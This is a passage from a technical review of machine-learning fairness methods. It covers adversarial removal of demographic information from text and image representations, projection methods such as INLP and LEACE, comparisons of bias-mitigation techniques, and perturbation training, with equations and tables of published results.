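Their proof covers the linear case. Let S be the real signal (the animal's shape), Y = cS the label, and Z = aS + bN the unwanted feature, where N is unrelated to S. The coefficient a is nonzero because of the way the pictures were collected. A perfect classifier outputs cS, and its covariance with Z is

Cov(cS, Z) = a·c·Var(S)

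This is zero only if the data are unbiased (a = 0), the label has nothing to do with the signal (c = 0), or the signal never varies. Training that pushes the covariance toward zero on biased data therefore weakens the classifier's link to the real signal. Holding the label fixed means subtracting the part of the covariance that the label explains:

a·c·Var(S) − [c²·Var(S) × a·c·Var(S)] / [c²·Var(S)] = 0

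The perfect classifier passes this second test, so enforcing it need not cost any accuracy.

Reimers and colleagues tested both criteria on small artificial pictures of crosses and squares. In training, every cross was green and every square violet, while in testing, color and shape were unrelated. With shape as the label, an ordinary network was 81.9% accurate, four existing adversarial methods scored between 73.6% and 77.1%, and three versions of the new criterion scored between 84.0% and 85.4%. The gains were small on real images of cats and dogs. When 20% of the dogs in training were dark-furred and 20% of the cats light-furred, accuracy was 84.5% for the ordinary network, 81.6% with plain independence and 85.5% with independence given the label.

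The choice of criterion doesn't fully explain the results. Zhang and colleagues' adversary for equalized odds, one of the four existing methods, also takes the label into account, yet it did worse than the ordinary network on the artificial pictures. Reimers and colleagues measured dependence differently, which evidently mattered too.

The proof also assumes that the unwanted feature is unrelated to the label once the system is in use. Reimers and colleagues give the counterexample of a system that predicts absence from work. Pregnancy makes sex relevant to the true answer, so their model of bias does not apply, even if an employer wants the effect ignored. COCO and imSitu do not fully meet the assumption either, because gender and activity remain linked in their test pictures. A criterion that improves accuracy on unbiased pictures might not improve it on these datasets, and nobody in these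 studies tested that.

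## Tweets and hidden demographic information: when a defeated adversary proves little

In the photograph experiments, adversarial training lowered leakage, but attackers could still recover some information about gender. An experiment on text shows more precisely how little an adversary's failure proves, because the adversary and the attacker had the same design and used the same data. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained networks to classify tweets while hiding the author's race, gender or age. The adversary ended up predicting the attribute no better than chance, but the attacker could still recover it.

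### What the tweets leaked

Elazar and Goldberg used two tasks with no obvious connection to demographics. One was to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative. They took the answer from the tweet's emojis, then deleted the emojis. The other was to predict whether a tweet had mentioned another user, with the mention removed.

The race labels came from a collection of tweets classified as African American English or Standard American English based on their words and the author's location. Language therefore predicts these labels unusually well. The labels for gender and age (18–34, or 35 and over) came from the profiles of 436 users, with up to 1,000 tweets each. Each training set had about 160,000 tweets.

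A recurrent network, which reads words in order, turned each tweet into a list of 300 numbers, and a small classifier predicted the task label from that list. In the balanced data, every combination of group and task label was equally common. In the unbalanced data, one group wrote 80% of the tweets with one label and 20% of those with the other. The attacker trained on balanced data in both cases, so it could not identify the group just by working out the sentiment. Random guessing would give the attacker 50% accuracy.

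| Task and attribute | Leakage, unbalanced data | Leakage, balanced data | Leakage, balanced data with adversary | Task accuracy, balanced data | Task accuracy, balanced data with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 73.5% | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% | 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 73.8% | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% | 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 64.0% | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.7% | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% | 72.5% |

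As with the photographs, balancing the data did not stop the networks from encoding the group. The problem also affects models that developers download and reuse. A classifier could predict race with 84.7% accuracy from the internal representations of DeepMoji, a public network trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict emojis. That is slightly more than the 83.9% that Elazar and Goldberg got by training a network specifically to predict race.

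### The same design, but a different result

For sentiment and race, the encoder (the part that turns tweets into numbers) still retained information about race after the adversary was doing no better than guessing. The adversary's accuracy soon fell to around 50% and stayed there, reaching 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained an attacker with the same architecture on the same tweets. It recovered race 56.0% of the time, and 59.7% of the time on tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training.

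With 10,000 test tweets, 56.0% is far too high to be luck. Overfitting does not explain it either, because attackers also recovered the attributes from the encoder's training tweets, between 58.1% and 64.3% of the time across the four pairs. They should have failed on those tweets if the encoder had merely memorized how to hide race in them.

The adversary fails more easily than the attacker because its target keeps moving. Write θ for the encoder's weights and a for the adversary's. Ideally, the encoder would train against the best possible adversary, whose loss is the minimum of L_A(θ, a) over all a. In practice it trains against the current adversary, a_t, and

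L_A(θ, a_t) ≥ min over a of L_A(θ, a)

The loss that developers see during training can therefore make the attribute look better hidden than it is. As an extreme example, suppose an encoder produces two numbers, and the first is +1 for group A and −1 for group B. An adversary that reads the first number is always right. If the encoder moves this difference to the second number, the adversary's accuracy drops to 50%, although a new attacker could soon learn to read the second number and be right every time. Real encoders change gradually and destroy some of the information, as the table shows. But an attacker trains against a fixed encoder and can continue until it stops improving.

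An attacker can also fail for trivial reasons. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (2021) reexamined adversarial methods that had reportedly hidden a protected attribute almost perfectly in the Adult census data. A classifier with the same architecture as the adversary could not predict the attribute at all from the raw representations, but it could after standard scaling, which gives every feature the same average and spread.

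A successful attack can also mislead. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, a follow-up that Elazar co-wrote, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019) found that attackers on the mention task did poorly on new tweets, whether from the same source or elsewhere. This was true even for the network trained without an adversary, so the attackers had apparently learned correlations peculiar to one sample. The gender and age data covered only 436 users, so the attackers may have learned some individuals' habits. The 59.7% result on unseen tweets doesn't contradict this finding, because it came from a different task, sentiment. A convincing test needs several kinds of attacker and data from new people.

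### Making the adversary stronger

Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, different penalty weights and several adversaries at once. For sentiment and race on balanced data:

- **Size.** Adversaries with 500 to 8,000 hidden units, instead of 300, left leakage between 56.2% and 58.1%, so none improved on the original 56.0%.
- **Penalty weight.** Weights from 0.5 to 3 gave leakage between 56.8% and 60.2%. At 5, the network could no longer learn sentiment.
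- **Number of adversaries.** Two adversaries left leakage at 57.4%, and five lowered it to 54.8%. With ten, the main task would not train.

No setting worked best in every case. For gender, five adversaries lowered leakage to 54.1%. For age, a penalty weight of 5 lowered it to 53.2%, but an adversary with 5,000 units left it at 60.2%, above the 59.4% without an adversary. On the unbalanced sentiment data, a single adversary cut race leakage from 73.5% to 60.6%, and five cut it to 58.6%, while task accuracy fell from 79.5% to 71.5%.

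To find where the information survived, the researchers combined parts of a leaky network and a well-guarded one. Leakage was 67.8% with the leaky network's recurrent layer and the guarded network's word vectors, but only 59.3% with the opposite combination. Most of the leakage therefore came from how the network combined words. Rare words also contributed, since the tweets that attackers consistently classified correctly contained rarer words. Perhaps these words appeared too rarely in training for the adversary to remove their link to a group.

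### From leakage to unfair decisions

Elazar and Goldberg measured leakage, and did not check whether the classifiers treated the groups differently. When the groups are equal in size, there is an exact relationship between the two. Any yes-or-no decision can serve as an attack, by guessing group A whenever the decision is positive. If the gap between the groups' rates of positive decisions is d, this guess is right with probability 1/2 + d/2. So if the best possible attacker has accuracy a, no decision based on the representation can have a gap larger than

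2a − 1

An attacker with 56% accuracy shows that a decision rule built from the representation could have a 12-point gap. The sentiment classifier's own gap could be anywhere from zero up to the limit set by the best possible attacker, and nobody knows that limit. A classifier can ignore information that its representation contains. If one number in the representation gives the group and the final layer gives that number a weight of zero, leakage is 100% but the predictions may still be independent of the group.

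Hiding the attribute completely is thus sufficient but not necessary for demographic parity, and it is not even sufficient for equalized odds. Elazar and Goldberg argue in an appendix that it is sufficient when the data are balanced, but that step of their proof does not follow. A classifier could be right about every tweet from group A and wrong about every tweet from group B. On balanced data, half of each group would still receive a positive prediction, so the prediction would reveal nothing about the group even though all the errors fall on group B.

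Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, measured both leakage and error rates on tweets from the same dialect collection. They kept DeepMoji fixed and trained two layers on top of it to predict sentiment. Their remedy uses several adversaries and penalizes them for learning similar features:

λ_diff × Σ ‖h_iᵀ h_j‖², over all pairs of different adversaries

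Here h_i is the set of features that adversary i extracts. The penalty is smallest when the adversaries' features are orthogonal, meaning they do not overlap, so it pushes each adversary to detect different traces of race. Without the penalty, adversaries with different random starting weights tend to learn much the same features. These are averages of ten runs, tested on balanced data.

| | Accuracy | True positive gap (points) | True negative gap (points) | Leakage from last hidden layer | Leakage from output |
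|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 71.6% | 31.8 | 48.4 | 85.6% | 70.1% |
| One adversary | 74.3% | 13.0 | 28.6 | 84.3% | 61.5% |
| Three ordinary adversaries | 74.1% | 12.0 | 31.8 | 85.3% | 63.2% |
| Diverse adversaries | 74.5% | 8.4 | 24.7 | 84.5% | 61.1% |

The diverse adversaries cut the gap in true positive rates by almost three quarters, while leakage from the hidden layer fell by only one point. Checking only that layer would have suggested that adversarial training had done almost nothing. Most of the improvement came from the first adversary, though diversity narrowed the gaps further and made the results more consistent between runs. Accuracy rose because race did not predict sentiment in the balanced test data, so relying on it caused errors. The gap in true negative rates is still large, at 24.7 points.

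These figures can be used to estimate amplification, which Han and colleagues did not measure. In the training data, 80% of the tweets in one dialect and 20% of those in the other were happy, a gap of 60 points. The test data had no gap. If both error gaps point the same way, the model without an adversary predicted a gap of about 40 points, and the model with diverse adversaries about 17. Both models therefore show amplification relative to the test labels but not relative to the training data.

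### Removing linear traces

Linear projection avoids the contest between two networks. It takes an already trained representation and deletes the directions that reveal the group. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a version called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the protected attribute from the representation x. Its weights form a vector w.
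2. Remove the part of x that lies along w, by replacing x with x − [(w·x)/(w·w)]w. The classifier's score w·x is then zero for everyone.
3. Train a new linear classifier on what is left, and repeat until no linear classifier beats guessing.

After 35 rounds on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at separating words associated with men from words associated with women fell from 100% to 49.3%. But a neural network with one hidden layer could still separate them with 85.0% accuracy.

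On the sentiment tweets, INLP cut the true positive gap from 0.45 to 0.15 when the data were split 80/20, but accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. On balanced data, the gap fell only from 0.19 to 0.16, and accuracy hardly changed. When Han and colleagues also tested INLP, it lowered hidden-layer leakage to 66.6%, much further than any of their adversaries did. But its true positive gap was 25.1 points, compared with 8.4 for the diverse adversaries, so ranking these methods by leakage would put the less fair one first.

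The repeated rounds are mostly unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection, along the line between the two groups' averages, hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the other information less. *LEACE* (2023) explains why by proving that no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, exactly when all groups have the same average representation. A linear predictor's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average representation, so when those representations are identical, every group gets the same average score and the predictor can't beat a constant guess.

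The method of the same name achieves this with the smallest possible change to the representation:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the overall average. W rescales the data to vary equally in every direction, P picks out the directions in which the group averages differ, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula requires no adversary and no training process that could fail to converge.

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear attackers and only the data used to calculate the formula. Suppose a feature is always 0 for group A, and for group B is −1 half the time and +1 the other half. Both groups average 0, so a logistic regression would learn to ignore the feature, but its square identifies the group every time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to features from four image networks, for 85 pairs of attributes in a set of celebrity photographs. On new photographs,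 linear attackers had an average AUC of 53.8% to 55.4%, where guessing gives 50%, while neural network attackers reached 86.3% to 90.3%.

*Shielded Representations* (2023) extends the projection idea by using neural networks to find what to remove. But *LEACE* conjectures that blocking every nonlinear attacker will damage the rest of the representation unless you know in detail how the data arose.

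Even linear models can remain unfair after LEACE. Its designers tested it on short biographies, with a classifier that predicted each person's profession from BERT features. Applying LEACE cut the average gap in true positive rates between men and women from 0.198 to 0.084, and accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they retrained the classifier on the altered features, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap widened to 0.158.

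This is consistent with the theorem, because the theorem concerns the average over everyone, while the gap compares men and women in the same profession. He and colleagues prove that the two aims conflict whenever the outcome and the attribute are linked, which is the same conflict as the one between demographic parity and equalized odds. Suppose 80% of group A and 20% of group B have the outcome, and a linear model scores people 1 if they have it and 0 if they do not, so the groups' average scores are 0.8 and 0.2. LEACE requires equal averages, so a linear score that still separates the outcomes by one point in each group must rate members of A 0.6 points lower than members of B with the same outcome.

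He and colleagues therefore equalize the averages separately among people with the outcome and people without it. They tested this on chest X-rays, where the outcome was a collapsed lung and the attribute to hide was a chest tube, a common treatment for it. LEACE lowered a linear model's AUC for detecting collapsed lungs from 90.7% to 73.1%, while their version lowered it only to 86.5%. Attackers who knew the diagnosis could detect the tube about equally well after either method, with AUCs of 77.1% and 76.7%.

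*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about hiding demographic information in general. When group and outcome are linked, removing all of this information conflicts with most fairness criteria, but models often encode more about the group than they need, and reducing that excess can help. The paper recommends keeping the least group information that still allows accurate and fair predictions.

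### A limit on the worst case

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, directly account for the difference between an adversary and an attacker. The user sets a limit ε on the gap in positive predictions and an acceptable probability δ of exceeding it. The guarantee is meant to cover every model that anyone later trains on the representation, including one built to discriminate.

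They set aside 10% of the training data and use the rest to train a representation, with an adversary helping to keep the gap down. They then fix the representation and train a separate adversary on it, which does the job of an attacker. This works as a test of fairness because, for a yes-or-no prediction Ŷ and a protected attribute Z with two values,

gap in positive predictions = |Cov(Ŷ, Z)| / Var(Z)

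The prediction with the largest gap is therefore the one that varies most closely with the attribute, and an optimal attacker would find it. The last step runs the attacker on held-out data and calculates a confidence interval for the gap. If the interval's upper end is above ε, the program returns "No Solution Found". It does not test another representation on the same data, because one would eventually pass by luck.

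Suppose the attacker guesses "woman" for 53% of 1,000 women and 48% of 1,000 men. The measured gap is 5 points, and with δ = 0.1 the interval runs from about 1.3 to 8.7 points. The representation would pass with a limit of 12 points and fail with a limit of 8.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on two census datasets and one health dataset, with 20 training runs for each limit and δ = 0.1. It found a solution in at least 90% of runs and stayed within the limit in at least 90%. Several competing methods, including the adversarial method LAFTR, met the limit on validation data but often exceeded it on test data. The limits for the Adult data, from 4 to 16 points, were all smaller than the gap in the recorded incomes, so a model that stayed within them could not have widened that gap.

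Strict limits make training harder and predictions worse. With ε = 0.035 and δ = 0.01 on the Adult data, the first settings tried never produced a solution. More cautious settings did, but the AUC for predicting income was at most 0.59, and the most cautious settings gave 0.50, no better than guessing. The guarantee also assumes that future data resemble the training data.

Above all, the certified limit assumes an optimal attacker, which Luo and colleagues can only approximate by training a network. If a better attacker exists, the true worst case may exceed that limit. They also tried a version that needs no attacker and instead limits the mutual information between representation and attribute, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. To guarantee a gap of at most 20 points, this version had to keep the mutual information below 0.0044. This pushed the actual gap close to zero,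 far below the requested limit, and made the income predictions much less accurate.

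## Adversarial debiasing compared with other methods

Adversarial debiasing is a complicated way to pursue a fairness criterion, because a second network has to detect a gap between groups before the predictor can close it. Several simpler methods try to reduce the gap directly, and large comparisons have tested them against adversarial debiasing. These comparisons mostly measured gaps in positive predictions, error rates or accuracy. Only the comparison on decision thresholds includes a case that compares a model's predictions with the outcomes in its data closely enough to show amplification. In the others, a smaller gap could mean less amplified bias, less bias inherited from the data, or both.

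### Three simpler methods

Reweighting changes how much each training example counts. An example from group g with outcome y gets the weight

P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y)

If 70 of the 100 people in group A and 30 of the 100 people in group B have the outcome, each A member with the outcome gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.35 = 0.71, and each B member with the outcome gets 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.15 = 1.67. The weighted count of people with the outcome is then 50 in each group, so the group no longer predicts the outcome, and no feature or label has changed. But the experiments on balanced photographs showed that a model can still pick up group differences from things that nobody labeled.

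A direct penalty adds the gap itself to the predictor's loss:

L_P + λ × |average score in group A − average score in group B|

For equality of opportunity, the penalty compares the groups' average scores only among people who have the chosen outcome. This method doesn't require training a second network, but equal averages do not guarantee equal decisions. If everyone in group A scores 0.45, while half of group B scores 0.9 and the other half 0, both averages are 0.45. With a cut-off of 0.5, half of B and nobody in A would get a positive prediction. A good adversary would detect this difference, but the penalty would be zero because the averages are equal.

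Group-specific thresholds leave the trained model unchanged and set a different cut-off score for each group, for example 0.6 for group A and 0.4 for group B. Hardt and colleagues proposed this for equalized odds, which sometimes also requires choosing at random between two cut-offs within a group. Thresholds work with any model that outputs a score, including one bought from a vendor. However, they require each person's group label at the time of the decision, whereas adversarial debiasing requires group labels only during training.

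### Seventeen methods on eight tasks

*A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared 17 methods on five datasets about income, reoffending, credit risk, bank marketing and use of medical care. Some datasets have two protected attributes, so there were eight tasks in total. The researchers applied the methods to seven kinds of model, from logistic regression to neural networks, and repeated every test 50 times with a new split of the data.

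The methods significantly improved fairness in 46% of scenarios, averaged over four fairness measures. In 25% of scenarios, both fairness and predictive performance got worse.

To judge the trade-offs, Chen and colleagues used a deliberately crude baseline. It takes an ordinary model and replaces a random share of its predictions with the more common class. This shrinks the gaps between groups, since more and more people get the same answer, but it wastes accuracy. A method has a good trade-off only if it beats this baseline. (Wang and colleagues' comparison with random noise on photographs followed the same logic.)

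The table gives each method's average rank among the 17 methods (lower is better) and the share of scenarios in which it had the best trade-off or tied for it.

| | Rank on gap in positive predictions | Rank on gap in true positive rates | Rank on accuracy | Best trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial debiasing | 10 | 13 | 5 | 16% |
| Reweighting | 5 | 7 | 4 | 13% |
| Prejudice Remover (a direct penalty) | 6 | 8 | 7 | 18% |
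| Equalized odds correction after training | 6 | 5 | 9 | 4% |
| Learning Fair Representations | 2 | 3 | 14 | 10% |
| Fairway | 10 | 10 | 2 | 30% |

Fairway, which removes ambiguous training examples and then optimizes fairness and accuracy together, ranked first most often. Reweighting was the most dependable method. It beat the crude baseline, or improved both fairness and performance, in 77% of cases, but worsened both in 12%. Learning Fair Representations, which hides group information in the data before training, reduced gaps in the most scenarios but usually made performance much worse.

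The performance of adversarial debiasing depended heavily on the task. For predicting reoffending from the same court records, it had the best trade-off in 63% of scenarios when the protected attribute was race, but in none when it was sex. It also never came first on the credit-risk or bank-marketing tasks. Success with one protected attribute is therefore weak evidence of success with another, even within a single dataset.

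The ranks suggest that adversarial debiasing preserved accuracy but left large gaps between groups, as a weak penalty would. Chen and colleagues used the AIF360 version, whose default penalty weight is only 0.1, and they describe no search for a better one. Their results are therefore a reasonable guide to what a developer gets from the toolkit with little tuning, but not to the best the method can do. AIF360's adversarial method also trains its own neural network, so some of the differences may come from changing the model rather than from removing bias.

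### Several biases at once

In the tasks above, the protected attribute is a single known column. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, tested what happens when a model can exploit many correlations at once. They compared seven methods with ordinary training on three collections of images:

- **CelebA.** The model predicts whether a celebrity has blond hair. Blond men make up only 0.86% of the training pictures, so the model tends to get them wrong.
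- **Biased MNIST.** The model recognizes a handwritten digit in a grid. Seven other features, such as the digit's color, its position and the background color, each match the digit 70% of the time in training. In the test images, they match only as often as chance would predict.
- **GQA.** The model answers questions about pictures, in which objects, wording and answers are correlated in countless ways.

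Five of the methods use labels for the source of bias. Learning Not to Learn, the adversarial method, uses gradient reversal to hide the labeled feature. Upweighting divides each example's loss by the size of its group, where a group is a combination of traits, such as blond men. Group DRO concentrates training on whichever group has the highest loss. The scores below are accuracies averaged over groups, so rare groups count as much as common ones.

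| | Uses bias labels | CelebA | Biased MNIST | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 80.3 | 42.0 | 44.8 |
| Learning Not to Learn (adversarial) | Yes | 79.2 | 40.6 | 28.6 |
| Upweighting | Yes | 87.4 | 30.1 | 30.0 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 88.5 | 27.2 | 26.4 |
| Learning from Failure | No | 77.8 | 56.6 | 45.1 |
| Spectral decoupling | No | 88.6 | 41.3 | 46.9 |

Three of the five methods with labels gained seven or eight points on CelebA, but all five did worse than ordinary training on the other two datasets. Adversarial debiasing lost 1.1 points on CelebA, which could be chance because Shrestha and colleagues ran the CelebA and GQA tests only once. Its 16-point loss on GQA is harder to attribute to chance.

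The methods failed on Biased MNIST partly because labeling one feature left the models free to exploit six others. Upweighting and Group DRO reduced reliance on the labeled feature, but the adversarial network relied on labeled and unlabeled features about equally. Even with all seven features labeled, none of these methods matched ordinary training. On GQA, the adversary's accuracy was 42.9% when the labels defined two groups and 10.7% when they defined 133,328.

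The other two methods in the table need no bias labels. Learning from Failure trains a deliberately biased helper network and gives more weight to the examples that network gets wrong. Spectral decoupling penalizes large output scores to discourage a network from relying only on the dominant features. Neither performed best in every comparison, but both avoid the need to list every bias in advance.

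These scores measure whether a model works for rare groups, not whether it amplifies bias. In the hair-color results, methods that improved accuracy on blond people lost some accuracy on everyone else, which suggests that they shifted the model's predictions toward "blond" more than they improved its recognition of blond hair.

### One model from an unstable method

Averages can hide how much a method's results vary between runs. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on the Adult census data, with sex as the protected attribute. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations, and the gaps are in percentage points.

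| | Accuracy | Gap in positive predictions | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 85.6% ± 0.3 | 16.52 ± 0.91 | 8.43 ± 3.20 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.6% ± 1.3 | 16.3 ± 7.5 | 14.2 ± 8.6 |
| Direct penalty on the gap in positive predictions | 82.4% ± 0.4 | 1.29 ± 0.95 | 20.15 ± 1.13 |
| Equalized odds correction after training | 80.3% ± 0.8 | 5.75 ± 1.67 | 2.12 ± 1.44 |
| Cauchy-Schwarz penalty | 83.3% ± 0.5 | 2.42 ± 0.85 | 2.27 ± 1.04 |

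On average, the adversary lowered accuracy by four points and did not change the gap in positive predictions. The direct penalty nearly closed that gap but more than doubled the gap in true positive rates, because the two criteria conflict. In these data, 31% of men and 11% of women are high earners. A model that must select 20% of each group can select at most 20 of every 31 high-earning men, or 65%, but could select every high-earning woman. Liu and colleagues' Cauchy-Schwarz penalty kept both gaps small. It compares the whole distribution of scores in each group instead of the averages.

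The adversary's spread of 7.5 points across runs matters as much as its average, because a developer releases only one model. If the results roughly follow a bell curve, about one run in six would leave a gap below 9 points, and about one in six a gap above 24. A single run would have almost an even chance of leaving a wider gap than ordinary training does.

About three runs in ten would also produce a gap wider than the 20-point gap in the recorded incomes, which would almost never happen with ordinary training. If those wider gaps favored men, debiasing would have created amplification that the ordinarily trained model did not have. This estimate is rough, and Liu and colleagues report only the size of each gap, not its direction.

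Their main results come from ten different splits of the data, so some of the spread reflects which people were in the test set. But the ordinary model's gap varied by less than a point, so the splits alone cannot explain a spread of 7.5 points. Adversarial training is evidently much more sensitive than ordinary training to small changes in its starting conditions or data.

A developer could exploit the spread by training many models and keeping the fairest. If the gaps follow the same bell curve, the best of ten models would have a gap of about 5 points. This would take ten times the training, and because the best result would be partly luck, the developer would need one set of held-out data to choose the model and another to confirm the choice. The developer would also have to repeat the search whenever the model was retrained. The direct penalty would not require this search, because almost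 any run would be acceptable.

It is doubtful that the comparison was fair to the adversary. The published search was about equally thorough for the adversary, with ten penalty weights from 0.5 to 3.5, and the direct penalty, with eleven from 0.5 to 4. For the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty, it covered fifteen weights from one millionth to 150. But a direct penalty has little else to tune, while an adversary also has a size, a learning rate and a training schedule, none of which the search varied.

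Other results on the same data suggest that better tuning would have helped. Zhang and colleagues' adversary needed its own training schedule, and CDEI's adversary nearly closed the gap in positive predictions at about the same accuracy as the direct penalties here. The 16.3-point average is therefore not the best the method can do, but it shows what can happen when a competent team trains an adversary with the same routine as the other methods.

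### When separate thresholds help and when they harm

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied Fairlearn's threshold tool in eight evaluations, two of which used the same law-school records. The others covered reoffending, income, consumer loans, farm loans, medical care and school grades. The study did not test adversarial debiasing, but it shows that threshold adjustment, a simpler method, can fail too.

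The tool was more likely to narrow large gaps than small ones. When it aimed for demographic parity, it narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where the original gap was above 20 percentage points. For one law-school model, the gap fell from 35.1 points to 3.0. The tool widened the gap in 3 of the 4 cases where it was originally below 5 points. One farm-loan model's gap grew from 0.9 points to 3.1, so a lender that applied the tool as a precaution would have made a very small disparity larger.

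The five failures among the large gaps had two causes, both avoidable:

- **Tiny groups.** The gap is the difference between the most and least favored groups, however small they are. The test data on reoffending included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, whose results could swing the whole measure. When Narla counted only groups with at least 30 test records, the tool narrowed the gap in 13 of the 14 cases.
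- **Reused training data.** The last failure was a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, which had fitted its training records perfectly. Thresholds chosen on those records did not suit new ones, and the gap in predicted school grades grew from 23.5 points to 36.3. Thresholds chosen on held-out records cut it to 0.7.

The consumer-loan results show amplification. In the data, borrowers in the lowest quarter of incomes defaulted 1.44 times as often as those in the highest quarter. One model predicted default 2.78 times as often for the lowest quarter as for the highest, and another 1.83 times as often. Yet Narla classed both models as nearly fair, because they predicted so few defaults that the difference between income groups was at most 2.4 percentage points. Since 20% of borrowers actually defaulted, the real difference was probably around 7 points. The census model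 also amplified the ratio between groups while reducing the difference. A developer who screened only for large differences would not correct this bias.

Separate thresholds lowered the 2.78 ratio to 0.97 by raising the share of borrowers flagged in every income group, from under 4% to about 40%, twice the true default rate. Part of that rise comes from the tool's settings, which weighted defaulters and non-defaulters equally when measuring accuracy, while the original model used a standard cut-off. Narla did not run the thresholds without the fairness constraint, so the effect of the settings cannot be separated from the effect of the constraint.

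The same problem affects the accuracy figures. On the law-school data, closing almost the same gap lowered one model's accuracy by 15.9 points and another's by only 1.0.

### Perturbation training

Perturbation training, which uses inputs altered to fool the model, can widen gaps between the classes that the model predicts. Suppose two classes are equally common, and the model separates them by a cut-off on one feature. Class 1 has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while class 2 has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If the model is trained to withstand shifts of up to 0.5 in the feature, the best cut-off changes, because in the worst case every example moves 0.5 toward the other class.

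| | Ordinary training | Perturbation training |
|---|---|---|
| Best cut-off | −0.17 | 0.12 |
| Class 1 errors, unaltered inputs | 5% | 1% |
| Class 2 errors, unaltered inputs | 12% | 19% |
| Class 1 errors, altered inputs | 25% | 11% |
| Class 2 errors, altered inputs | 25% | 35% |

The cut-off moves away from class 1 because its examples are packed closely together, so the move prevents more errors in class 1 than it adds in class 2. The average error on altered inputs falls from 25% to 23%, but nearly all the added errors are in class 2, which was already harder to recognize. The model also predicts class 1 for 59% of inputs instead of 54%, although each class makes up half of the data.

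Xu, Liu and colleagues' *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2021) concerns fairness between output classes, such as kinds of object. A gap between classes leads to a gap between groups of people only if the groups differ in how often they belong to each class or in how easy they are to classify.

Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, measured the effect on protected groups directly. They trained models on the Adult data without the sex column and altered numerical inputs such as age and working hours. They then added a fairness budget τ, which requires that

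(average score for men − average score for women)² ≤ τ

With τ = 0.015, the average scores may differ by at most 12.2 percentage points. The results are averages over three runs of a small neural network. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on high earners and the accuracy on low earners. Each gap is the men's rate minus the women's, in percentage points.

| | Ordinary training | Perturbation training | Perturbation training with budget |
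|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, unaltered inputs | 78.3% | 77.5% | 74.3% |
| Gap in positive predictions, unaltered inputs | 18.6 | 18.3 | 10.0 |
| Gap in true positive rates, unaltered inputs | 8.0 | 8.7 | −8.7 |
| Balanced accuracy, altered inputs | 62.8% | 74.2% | 71.1% |
| Gap in positive predictions, altered inputs | 24.2 | 18.9 | 9.6 |

Perturbation training barely changed the gap in positive predictions on unaltered inputs, but it prevented the gap from growing when someone tampered with the inputs. Rivas and Frank use "amplification" to mean this growth under attack, not an excess over the gap in the training data. Under attack, the ordinary model amplified bias in both senses, because its 24.2-point gap also exceeded the 20-point gap in the recorded incomes. Perturbation training kept the gap just below 20 points.

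The budget almost halved the remaining gap, mainly by reducing positive predictions for men while increasing them only slightly for women. It also reversed the gap in true positive rates, so that high-earning men became less likely to be identified than high-earning women. The same conflict appeared with the direct penalty. Because Rivas and Frank did not test the budget without perturbations, their results are no evidence that perturbation training helped reduce the gap on ordinary inputs.

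Altered inputs can reduce reliance on bias if the alterations target the biased cue. Lim, Kim and colleagues, in *BiasAdv*, do this without group labels, using a helper network that they train to be biased. Its loss gives more weight to examples that it already finds easy, so it learns whatever shortcut works for most of the data. For each training image x with label y, the method then looks for a small alteration δ that maximizes

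L_helper(x + δ, y) − c × L_main(x + δ, y)

The first term rewards alterations that fool the helper, and the second, weighted by c, penalizes those that also fool the main model. For example, if gender is correlated with age in a set of face photographs, the helper may predict age from gender. An alteration that fools only the helper should disrupt the signs of gender and leave the signs of age intact. The main model trains on the original and altered images with the same age labels, so gender becomes a less reliable predictor of age.

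Lim and colleagues tested this on those photographs by adding it to Learning from Failure. Accuracy improved at every setting they tried, both overall and on people who did not fit the usual link between gender and age. They did not measure amplification, but less reliance on gender should also reduce any amplification that this reliance causes.

The method works only if the helper model learns the unwanted cue. If the group is harder to recognize than the outcome, as in some of Hall and colleagues' tests, the helper model could learn the real signal instead. The alterations would then train the main model to ignore that signal.

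## A content-policy classifier at Google: adversarial training in a working product

The comparisons above used public datasets in which every record has a group label, and nobody had to maintain the models afterward. In *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019) describe a rare test of adversarial debiasing on an unnamed product in daily use at Google.

### The classifier and its errors

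The classifier predicts whether an item breaks a product policy. If the prediction is above a threshold, Google acts against the item, much as a website might remove an abusive comment. A mistake then harms the user behind the item. Human raters give each item in a small sample a score from 0 to 1, and the model learns to predict the average score. Each rating is expensive, and because few items break the policy, a random sample contains few violations.

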